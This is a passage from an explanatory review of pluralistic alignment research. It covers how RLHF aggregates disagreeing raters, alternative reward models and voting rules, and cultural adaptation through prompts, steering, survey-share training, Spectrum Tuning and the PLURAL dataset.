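If training limits how far the model can drift from the original, RLHF's worst case is far worse and grows exponentially with k. In an example adapted from the paper's proof, there are three possible replies to a mourner: one in the local dialect, a plain one, and one in verse. To 97% of people, these are worth 1, 0.2 and 0. To the other 3%, the verse is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. Suppose that almost every comparison in the data includes the dialect reply. At k = 5, the plain reply beats it 3.2% of the time, and the verse beats it 3.6% of the time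 because of the 3% who value verse. The reward model therefore scores verse above plain, although 71% of people would choose plain over verse. If the original model almost never writes in dialect and the limit keeps it that way, training pushes it toward verse. The average value of its replies then falls toward 0.03, the value of verse, when plain replies would have given 0.19.

This happens only if raters compared answers quite unlike those the model normally writes, which can occur when a company reuses somebody else's preference data. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the model writes the answers being compared.

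They find that a method called Nash learning always achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a limit on drift. Instead of scoring answers, it searches for a mixture of them that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture the model is allowed to produce. With the sermon among the candidates, it would choose the secular reply, which beats both of the others. But it does no better for minorities, since given groups A and B and no limit on drift, it would write X every time.

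### Ways to keep the disagreement

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single pooled score, and most of them require more information about the raters than companies usually record.

| Method | What it aims for | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | The spread of scores for each answer that best explains the choices | Ordinary anonymous comparisons |
| Mixture of reward models | A separate reward model for each group of like-minded raters | Several comparisons per rater, linked by an ID |
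| Latent profiles | Scores that depend on a numerical profile of the individual | Several comparisons from every person, including new users |
| Max-min | The highest possible reward for the worst-off group | A reward model for each group, all on a common scale |
| Voting rules and harm floors | A stated rule, or the best average that leaves nobody below a set level | An estimate of each person's preferences |

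Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method predicts a distribution of scores. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tried the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method had detected that the raters were applying different standards.

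A developer can then avoid divisive answers by using a low percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. When tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of the prompts. Another version of the method, using the first percentile, did so for 13% and was almost as good at judging helpfulness. But using a low percentile would suit mourners badly. If a prayer has a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and a bland reply has a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the prayer is better on average, but its first percentile is −3.7, against −0.7 for the bland reply. The method also doesn't identify which people wanted the prayer.

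Chakraborty and colleagues separate raters with different preferences by learning a mixture of reward models. They start with a fixed number of models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. Then they retrain each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps. In their test, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups, and every rater was in the right group after four rounds. Real people are much harder to group, because someone may agree with one group about prayer and with the other about politics. The developer also has to decide in advance how many groups to look for.

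Some reward models learn a latent profile for each person instead of sorting people into groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. PAL represents each person as a blend of a few typical raters, in proportions it learns from their choices, while VPL compresses those choices into a short list of numbers. Both can adapt to individuals, but a new user has no profile until they have rated something, and a list of numbers is hard to check. Oh and colleagues also note that researchers have tested these systems mainly on synthetic data or on preferences between images, and have reported averages over users instead of results for each population.

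Knowing each group's preferences doesn't settle what a single chatbot should do. Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise over models: (lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

Training repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and improves the model for that group. On one pair of simulated groups, the resulting chatbot's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. With ordinary RLHF on an equal mixture of the same groups, the figures were 56% and 52%. GPT-4 judged the answers, and with only 50 test prompts, such differences could easily be due to chance.

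Max-min has a deeper problem, because comparisons don't show which group is worst off. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so each group's zero point is arbitrary. In the example of groups A and B, ignoring the penalty for drift, a max-min model never writes X if Y scores zero for both groups. It writes X half the time if each group's two scores average zero, and 61% of the time if each group's less-liked answer scores zero. A developer has to choose one of these conventions, and the choice matters as much as the principle of helping the worst off. A small group with extreme demands could also gain something close to a veto.

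Wojtowicz and colleagues would prefer developers to state a voting rule openly. One option is random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences under this rule, and developers can generally build its average effects into a single model. But it ignores how strongly people feel, so it can do very badly when a few people care intensely and everyone else leans slightly the other way.

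Another option is to maximise average benefit while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, such as doing no worse than if the chatbot chose between answers at random. This amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. If the only question is X or Y, the guarantee would force a coin toss between groups A and B. Over many questions, the groups can compromise, with each getting its way on what matters most to it.

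Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset. Pooled RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising the average all left some people worse off than random answers would have. Harm floors prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. On this dataset and three others, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible average, so its worst case may be rare.

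The calculations assume that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of 15 known features. If religious tone is not one of them, a floor can't protect anyone who cares about it.

### Country labels, value profiles and 21 categories

Several of these methods need a description of each person, and the easiest to obtain is a label such as their country. Suppose that 80% of group A and 10% of group B prefer X, and that two countries of equal size contain only these groups. If group A makes up 80% of the first country and 60% of the second, then 66% of people in the first prefer X and 52% in the second. Knowing someone's country therefore improves little on the overall figure of 59%, whereas knowing their group would change the prediction to 80% or 10%.

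In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model uses only that description to predict the person's other ratings. Because the description is in plain words, the person could read and correct it.

One study measured how much each kind of information about a person improved predictions on four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. Profiles drawn from a person's ratings kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographic details usually added little, even with up to 18 facts per person. They did better than profiles only on the survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation predicted answers well.

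Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few clusters, each with one shared profile. For toxicity and political opinions, two clusters kept more than half the useful information, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. Clusters worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, perhaps because people disagree about these in more ways. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes the clusters as "far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size".

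The comparison somewhat favours profiles, because they are built from ratings on the same task they then predict. No result shows how much a country label helps on its own, and the results for PRISM, the most international dataset, were too noisy to support strong conclusions. A company could still use both profiles and demographics, since the combination generally gave the best predictions, but for a new user it may know only the country.

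Combining people's preferences would be easier if the list of preferences were shorter. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) reduce it to 21 categories. They took 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and used only those in English. They had GPT-4o guess why each voter had preferred the winner, which produced 4,469 different labels. They then merged similar labels and kept every category that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. The resulting 21 categories cover more than 89% of the original labels. They describe this as the share of "preference variation across individuals" that the categories capture, but it doesn't measure how individuals differ.

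The most common categories are clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). Almost everyone wants these, so they explain why people prefer one answer to another but not how people differ. When 50 people judged why someone else had preferred an answer, they chose "other reasons" only 8% of the time. This suggests that the list covers ordinary requests in English well, but we can't tell from it whether Brazilians and Germans want different things from a condolence message.

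### Tests on cultural data

Oh and colleagues adapted reward models to seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel, using ratings from PRISM. Their method compares each local choice with the verdict of a "global" reward model trained on general data. It drops many of the choices on which the two agree, since these teach nothing distinctive. It then reduces the influence of choices that strongly contradict the global model, using the weight

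W = min(exp(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), 1)

where r is the global model's score. If the global model scores the rejected reply 0.2 higher, the local choice keeps 82% of its influence, and if it scores it 2 higher, the choice keeps 14%.

An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project predicted local choices with an average accuracy of 58.6% before any local training, 62.1% after ordinary training on local data, and 63.4% with the tuned version of the new method. The largest improvement over ordinary training was about 7 points, for Mexico. A newer reward model, Tülu 3, averaged 62.6% before local training, 62.9% after ordinary training, and 61.8% with the tuned version, and the best variant reached only 63.0%.

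The method helped little where local raters were most distinctive. On choices that contradicted the global model, the OpenAssistant model predicted 27% correctly with ordinary training and 29% with the tuned method. Weighting without filtering scored 18%. Oh and colleagues reasonably want to limit the effect of mistakes and extreme opinions, but their formula can't distinguish an extreme opinion from a deeply held local custom. If devout Mexicans strongly preferred a prayer that the global model scored low, their choices would count least.

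On GlobalOpinionQA, similarity to national survey answers rose from 83% to 90% on average across four countries, though it fell slightly in Australia. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training on the same local data, so the filtering and weighting may not account for all of the improvement. PRISM's conversations are also nearly all in English, which is a serious limitation for Chile and Mexico.

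Before using a reward model abroad, a developer could test how well it identifies culturally appropriate replies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, called CARB, with 8,576 prompts in ten languages. The reward model must pick the one appropriate reply out of four. The best model chose correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Questions about values were the hardest and questions about safety the easiest.

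CARB seems useful for choosing a reward model. Among chatbots trained with 17 different reward models, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the chatbots did on other cultural tests, while scores on a translated general-purpose test explained less than 10%. But CARB treats each language as one culture with one best answer, even on questions from the World Values Survey, so a reward model could get full marks while ignoring every disagreement among Spanish speakers.

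The same researchers also tested what affects reward models' scores, using examples in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They changed either the central cultural fact in a reply or only the reply's surface, by rewording it, translating it or removing the culture's name. The best models' scores depended mainly on the fact, while weaker models' scores depended more on the surface. A chatbot trained on the weaker models' scores could therefore learn to mention Mexico often without learning about Mexican customs.

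To fix this, they trained a reward model to write out its criteria before it judges. On three of the languages, this raised a small model's CARB score from 63% to 79%. People who read the criteria might also be able to spot bad ones.

How developers process ratings can matter more than who supplies them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. At least two people rated each reply, and they disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on different versions of the ratings, and used GPT-4o-mini to score how toxic the models' answers were.

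| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, on a five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Keep every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Keep every rating except neutral ones, reduced to agree or disagree | −0.198 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

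Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's did. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. All three differences are smaller than the 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking the majority's. People within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group.

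Part of the advantage of keeping every rating could come from having more training data, about three ratings per reply instead of one. Requiring full agreement probably did poorly because it discards most of the replies. But averaging leaves only one rating per reply and did nearly as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves some information about how strongly people felt.

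Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. Their results support this for toxicity as measured by GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. They didn't test whether the outvoted raters preferred the resulting models.

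## How a model is moved toward a population's preferences

A company that knows what Brazilians want from a chatbot can adapt its model in several ways. The easiest is to mention Brazil in the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. The company can also look up local material for the model to use, alter the model's internal state as it writes, or train the model on Brazilians' answers. A prompt that only names the country relies on what the model has already learned about Brazilians. Training can add to that knowledge or correct it, but needs much more data.

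### Prompts

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Tao and colleagues asked GPT models to answer as an "average human being" in a given country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that naming the country reduced the models' cultural bias but did not remove it.

Newer models respond similarly. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Most leaned toward the United States when the prompt named no country. Prompts for six countries moved seven of the eight models closer to the intended culture. The models had trouble matching Japan and China, even though two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

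A model can move toward a country's average by stereotyping its people. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* found signs of this when comparing models with people in four Asian countries. Cultural prompts improved the match, but the simulated people varied less than the real ones and resembled some subgroups more than others. Tao's wording makes this more likely, because asking for the "average human being" does not encourage varied answers.

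A developer can instead tell the model that the user is from Brazil, without asking it to play a Brazilian. This better suits a mourner, who wants the model to understand them rather than impersonate someone. But in tests on five countries, Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of prompt reduced a model's error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Their prompt only said that the model could use the information, so a firmer instruction might have reduced the error more. Khan and colleagues used software to optimise a country prompt, which reduced the distance between models and countries by about two-thirds.

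In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi et al. (2024) used ideas from ethnography to write a more elaborate prompt. They had GPT-3.5 answer World Values Survey questions as particular Egyptian respondents, each described by region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They told the model to reason first about insiders' and outsiders' perspectives, the respondent's background and experiences, and the time and place. It gave the respondent's real answer 28% of the time, compared with 24% for an ordinary prompt containing the same description. Its accuracy also varied less across social classes and levels of education.

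These percentages are low partly because the test left out every question on which an Egyptian and a demographically matched American had given the same answer. It isn't clear how much the anthropology helped, because the longer prompt also let the model reason, while the ordinary prompt allowed it to give only the number of an option. Simply asking in Arabic raised exact matches by about as much, from 23% to 29%.

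The same kind of prompt can make results worse in other settings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, tested it on small Llama and Qwen models and reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The score for detecting offensive Arabic rose from 39 to 76, but the score for detecting gender bias in Chinese fell from 17 to 0. On questions about cultural knowledge, scores fell for four of five countries, including from 48 to 28 for Turkey.

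Putting survey results in the prompt has worked badly so far, though it seems more promising because the model no longer has to guess what people value. Agarwal and colleagues gave a model each country's scores on the nine GLOBE dimensions, and its answers were often no closer to the country's than before, even though the test used the same nine dimensions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, showed four models how people had answered five similar questions before asking about a new one. On their main test, all four did worse than with a prompt that only named the group. These were older models, and the required answer format may have hampered them. But a score of 4.2 for assertiveness also doesn't specify what a model should say to someone considering competing with colleagues for a promotion.

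### Retrieved examples and activation steering

A developer can give the model local examples instead of scores. In CultureManager, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o writes web searches about a culture and a task, then turns the results into about 1,000 labelled examples per culture. Ordinary retrieval adds relevant passages to the prompt, whereas the researchers use these examples to train a separate adapter for each culture. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. For each new input, the model picks the most relevant culture and the software switches on that culture's adapter.

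Averaged over two tasks per language, scores rose from 31 to 57 in Arabic and from 30 to 50 in Chinese, but only from 48 to 52 in Bengali. In Arabic, the anthropological prompt reached 56 without any training. The tasks involved detecting content such as spam and abuse, so we can't tell from them whether retrieved pages would make a chatbot better at consoling people.

Zhang and colleagues use a separate adapter for each culture because they think training one model on several cultures makes the cultures interfere with one another. Their evidence is mixed. When they trained a single model on survey answers from all five cultures rather than just one culture, average scores fell for four of the five. With an expanded version of the same data, scores rose for three.

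Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can add another list, a steering vector, to push the output in some direction:

v = average of (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)
h′ = h + α × v

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the model's activations for dilemma i paired with each of two opposite responses. The activation during text generation is h, its altered version is h′, and α sets the strength of the push. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses responses from opposite ends of a value dimension and leaves out all country names. This should keep national stereotypes out of the vector, but a developer needs survey data to choose α for Brazil.

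Steering is attractive because models seem to have cultural knowledge that they don't use, as the classifier trained on Gemma-2-9B's internal state suggested. The results are still modest. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) steered multilingual models with vectors for languages and concluded that steering is limited on its own. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tried one vector per country and suggests that a single fixed direction is a poor fit for a target with six attributes, though a more thorough search for the direction might help. *YaPO* (2026) learns its vectors through training instead of averaging. On fifteen cultural contexts, some of which share a language, its sparse vectors trained faster and more stably than ordinary ones. All these methods need access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't use them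 on a closed model.

### Training on answer shares

Surveys record what share of a group chose each option, and a developer can train a model to predict those shares directly. The model reads a question and the name of a group, and the developer looks at the probability it gives to each option's letter. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

loss = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

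where pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. In the car-free streets example, residents split 50–30–20. If the model gives the three options 90%, 9% and 1%, then

loss = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.09) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) = −0.29 + 0.36 + 0.60 = 0.67

Most of this comes from the 20% who want to keep current access, because the model gives their answer almost no probability. Each training step adjusts an option's raw score in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, the gap between the population's share and the model's, so the adjustments stop once the shares match. If the developer trained only on the most common answer, the adjustments would continue until the model chose broad expansion every time.

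Suh and colleagues collected 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups, such as people living in the South. They trained four pretrained models on this data and tested them on OpinionQA, which uses other rounds of the panel. For the best model, Llama-3-70B, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers from 0.138 to 0.094. Giving every option an equal share would produce a distance of 0.178. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.031, so training removed about two-fifths of the error above that level. Across the four models, the distance fell by 32% to 40% in the paper's detailed results, but by up to 46% in its summary.

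The improvement carried over to the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and to groups that were not in the training data. For Llama-2-7B, training closed 47% of the avoidable gap on average for groups it had trained on, and 45% for age groups it had not. The model was also using the group's name, since its predictions for six education levels differed from one another roughly as real people's answers do, even though it had trained on only two of them.

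All the respondents were American. Extra data brought diminishing returns, with a quarter of the questions and answers giving 72% to 78% of the improvement. The researchers extrapolate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B's distance down to 0.07, still more than twice what sampling error would produce.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same loss on World Values Survey results. They trained seven models on 46 countries and tested them on other countries, including eight in Africa, and on new questions. As a control, they also tested prompts that named a randomly chosen country instead of the right one. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

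| Test | Before training | After training | After training, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

New questions were harder than new countries. More worrying, the last column shows that between 76% and 89% of the improvement remained when the prompt named a random country, so most of what this model learned was how people everywhere tend to answer these questions. Averaged across all the tests, the share that remained in the other six models ranged from about half to nine-tenths.

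The predictions also varied less between countries than real answers did, both before and after training. Cao and colleagues advise against using any of these models to simulate surveys for now. They say their training produces a specialised tool, and they can't say whether it would make a model less biased in general use. For example, a model that correctly predicts how many Brazilians call religion very important may still write the same condolences as it did before training.

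### Training that keeps outputs varied

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) sought a more general remedy for the uniformity that ordinary post-training causes. They gathered more than 90 tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as survey answers, ratings, poems and random numbers. Each training example gives a description, such as "one person's answers to a values survey", followed by several outputs from the same source in random order. The model is trained to predict only the outputs, not the description.

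When the model predicts the first answer, its only input is the description, so the best prediction gives each possible answer a probability that matches how common it is. By the tenth answer, the input also includes nine earlier answers from the same person, and the model predicts best by adapting to them. The task therefore trains both distributional pluralism and steerability. The researchers train on the data only once, because repeated passes can make a model overconfident about particular answers.

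The Spectrum Tuning paper compares its method with the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama). Instruction-tuned models are the kind people usually chat with. The results here are averages over the three models.

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target shares | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
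| Distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts, given a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, given a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The first row covers seven datasets, including GlobalOpinionQA, that none of the models had trained on in this way. Most of the difference is between the instruction-tuned models and the other two, so Spectrum Tuning helps largely by avoiding the damage that instruction tuning does. Compared with pretrained models, Spectrum-tuned models matched the target shares better in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one.

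The tuned models are less impressive at predicting individuals. Given some of a person's World Values Survey answers, they predicted another answer correctly 42% to 44% of the time, compared with 39% to 41% for the instruction-tuned models. The tuned models' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely.

On standard tests with one right answer, Spectrum-tuned models did about as well as pretrained models and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. They also often failed to follow requests such as "in five words". A company probably wouldn't want to replace its chatbot with one, but could use one to write more varied candidate answers for raters.

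### PLURAL: from survey answers to preference data

The value surveys have better samples than existing preference datasets but contain no chatbot replies. Agarwal and colleagues built the PLURAL dataset by turning survey answers into preference data, starting from the joint European and World Values Survey file for 2017 to 2022.

The researchers regrouped the survey's items into the 59 sets in which respondents had seen them, such as a list of qualities that children should learn. They then sorted the sets using a scheme by the psychologist Milton Rokeach.

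| Type of belief | What it concerns | Example | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | How people ought to behave, or which goals are worth pursuing | Children should be obedient | Yes |
| Descriptive | What the world is like | Elections are fair | No |
| Primitive | Basic convictions and personal practices | Belief in God, attendance at services | No |

The researchers reasoned that only prescriptive beliefs indicate what advice an AI should give. Two of them labelled the sets independently and agreed on 80% of them. They kept the 35 sets that at least one of them had labelled prescriptive, added six after a second look, and dropped the other 18.

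PLURAL's filter removes information about whether people believe in God and how often they worship. The filter makes sense for advice about work or money, but it would make a chatbot worse at talking to mourners, because belief and worship habits are good clues to whether someone would welcome a prayer.

Next, the researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. Simulations showed that a sample of this size would reproduce the mix closely 99% of the time. The sample is still small for measuring opinions, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on an evenly split question. A religious minority that makes up 5% of a country contributes about five people.

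The researchers then gave a language model each person's demographic details and answers to one set of questions. The model wrote five situations in which that person might ask for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that went against them. In one situation, a worker at a factory with two accidents in a month asks whether to join an unofficial strike. The preferred reply advises against it and recommends reporting the danger through official channels. In a second stage, a model expanded these short replies into the kind a chatbot would write, without changing their positions. The researchers divided the work randomly among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, and report a total of roughly 500,000 comparisons.

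The models were instructed to take a side in each reply and argue strongly for it. The preferred and rejected replies therefore differ clearly in values, which Bhatia and colleagues found was rare in ordinary preference datasets. This difference is probably why DPO could change the model's stances here.

The synthetic replies kept most of the information in the survey answers. A classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from 78% of the time using the synthetic replies, compared with 89% using the original answers. People within each country also differed from one another about as much as they did in the original answers. In a check of 50 comparisons, 98% were faithful to the respondent's answers, but the researchers also found oddities, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

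### What the trained models did

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate adapters for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with about 18,000 comparisons each. The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the results with LLM-GLOBE, a benchmark that Karinshak and colleagues published in 2024. It has 100 open-ended dilemmas for each of GLOBE's nine dimensions, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward the best performers. GPT-5 Mini scored each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers calculated

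error = average over the nine dimensions of |model's mean score − country's GLOBE score|

Training reduced the error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, where it fell from 1.304 to 0.943. Training on Community Alignment data instead improved results moderately for India and not at all for Brazil, although that dataset supplied two to three times as many comparisons. On average, seven of the nine dimensions improved. Humane orientation got worse and gender egalitarianism barely changed, perhaps because the starting model's safety training works against less egalitarian answers.

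With 5,000 comparisons for India, the same procedure reduced the error by 18.1% when it started from real survey respondents and by 7.0% when it started from invented Indian personas. The size of the benefit also depends on the starting model, as two Qwen models improved by only 6% to 7% for Brazil. The Brazilian model kept its general ability, scoring 63.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 63.2% for the original model.

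The researchers also showed pairs of replies to 176 people recruited online and asked which reply in each pair was more typical of values in their country. The table shows how often people chose the PLURAL model's reply, adjusted for repeated answers by the same person.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

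The two Brazilian results and the overall result against Community Alignment were not statistically significant. One Indian evaluator described the PLURAL model's suggestion of a WhatsApp group to keep a scattered family in touch as "quintessentially Indian".

### Weak points in the experiment

In PLURAL, a language model decided what each survey answer implied about a real situation. Someone who values obedience in children may still want to strike over dangerous factory conditions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* gives reason to doubt such inferences, as it reports that people's answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted their priorities in concrete situations, and that these priorities could reverse from one topic to another. It also criticises synthetic data of this kind for recording a model's simulation instead of a community member's judgement. PLURAL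 is entirely in English, which prevents language differences from confounding the results but leaves open how a model trained on it would behave in Portuguese or Hindi.

The GLOBE benchmark's scores reflect only middle managers' views. A 5 from a manager answering a questionnaire also need not mean the same as a 5 from GPT-5 Mini rating a chatbot's reply, so a model could reduce its error without coming any closer to a country's values. The human test's results are valuable because this scale problem doesn't affect them.

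But the researchers chose the 36 prompts in that test because the two models' scores differed most on them, so people would probably notice less difference between the models on ordinary prompts. The Indian evaluators were mostly men under 30. Asking what is "typical" of a country may reward stereotypes. The researchers also asked people which reply was closer to their own values, but left those answers out of the analysis because the sample was too small to represent a population.

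The most serious weakness is that the five trained models were very similar. On average, two countries' GLOBE profiles differ by 0.494 points per dimension, while the models trained for them differ by only 0.089, so about 18% of the variation between countries was kept. SFT on the preferred replies kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so the dataset evidently contains differences between countries that DPO failed to pass on.

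This similarity also limits how much of the improvement can be specific to one country. If the Indian and Japanese models differ by the average amount, 0.089, the Japanese model's error for India is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, which is still 21% lower than the original model's. Training on Japanese answers would then have produced at least three-quarters of India's 27.7% improvement. The shared improvement may still be worthwhile, since all five countries could differ from Llama's defaults in the same direction. Researchers could measure how much each model learned about its own country by testing it against the other countries' profiles, much as Cao and colleagues did by naming random countries.

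Each adapter also combines the preferences of 100 people who disagree. PLURAL preserves their disagreement in the data, but DPO on the pooled comparisons can exaggerate the majority view, as it does with other preference data. The benchmark can't detect this, because it uses only one reply to each dilemma and compares averages.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares what each method needs and preserves. The methods were tested differently, so the table can't rank them by how well they match a population.

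| Method | Data needed | Match to the population | Variety kept | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a country | None | Usually closer to the average, sometimes through stereotypes | Less than among real people | Weights unchanged |
| Anthropological prompt | None | Small improvement for Egypt | Unclear | Helps some tasks and harms others |
| Adapters trained on web pages | Search results and sample tasks | Better on most detection tasks | Unclear | Unclear |
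| Activation steering | Pairs of contrasting responses | Modest so far | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training on answer shares | Survey results for many questions and groups | Much better on surveys, less so on new questions | Fits disagreement within groups, but countries vary too little | Produces a survey tool |
| Spectrum Tuning | Varied outputs from many tasks | As good as a pretrained model or better | High | Below an instruction-tuned model |
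| PLURAL with DPO | 100 survey respondents per country, plus synthetic replies | 16% to 28% less error on LLM-GLOBE | 18% of the variation between countries | No loss on MMLU |

A researcher piloting a survey should probably train on answer shares, since they need percentages as output. A company that wants to change its chatbot's advice needs something more like PLURAL. If it wants its models for different countries to stay distinct, the limited evidence so far suggests trying SFT as well as DPO.

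A country adapter may matter less for an individual mourner than one sentence in their message, such as a mention that they have just come from church.

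## Choosing whose preferences to follow, and when

A company that adapts its chatbot to Brazil has to decide which Brazilians' preferences to follow, and when to override them. Leaving the model unchanged doesn't avoid this choice, because its defaults already suit some people better than others. People who write with the model's help also tend to pick up its habits.

### What happens when the defaults stay

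Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Without being told to sound American, the model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food to Indians, and Christmas as the first festival.

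AI suggestions made up 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. The average cosine similarity between the two groups' essays, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A classifier's accuracy at telling Indian from American authors fell from 91% to 84% overall and from 83% to 60% on the emails. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55% on the emails written with AI.

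Some of this convergence would happen with any shared writing assistant, because both groups were accepting phrases from the same model. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked which group moved further toward the other. When only the Indians used AI, the similarity between the groups rose by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 when only the Americans did. The Indians moved further, but both effects are small, and their heavier use of suggestions may explain part of the difference.

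The suggestions also seem to have made some descriptions blander. One Indian writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with their family, while another, writing with AI, called it a time "filled with happiness and warmth". It is less clear whether the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Of the Indians who wrote unaided, 13 out of 24 chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 out of 36 with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

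Two of the paper's other claims are weak. It concludes that Americans benefited more, but AI reduced writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Americans gained more only when the gain is measured per accepted suggestion. The paper also reports that Indians edited suggestions in more of their essays (63.5% against 59.4%), but the test treated 100 random resamples of the same essays as new evidence, and the gap is smaller than its margin of error. The similarity test has a milder version of this problem, since it treats almost 7,000 pairs of essays by 118 people as independent.

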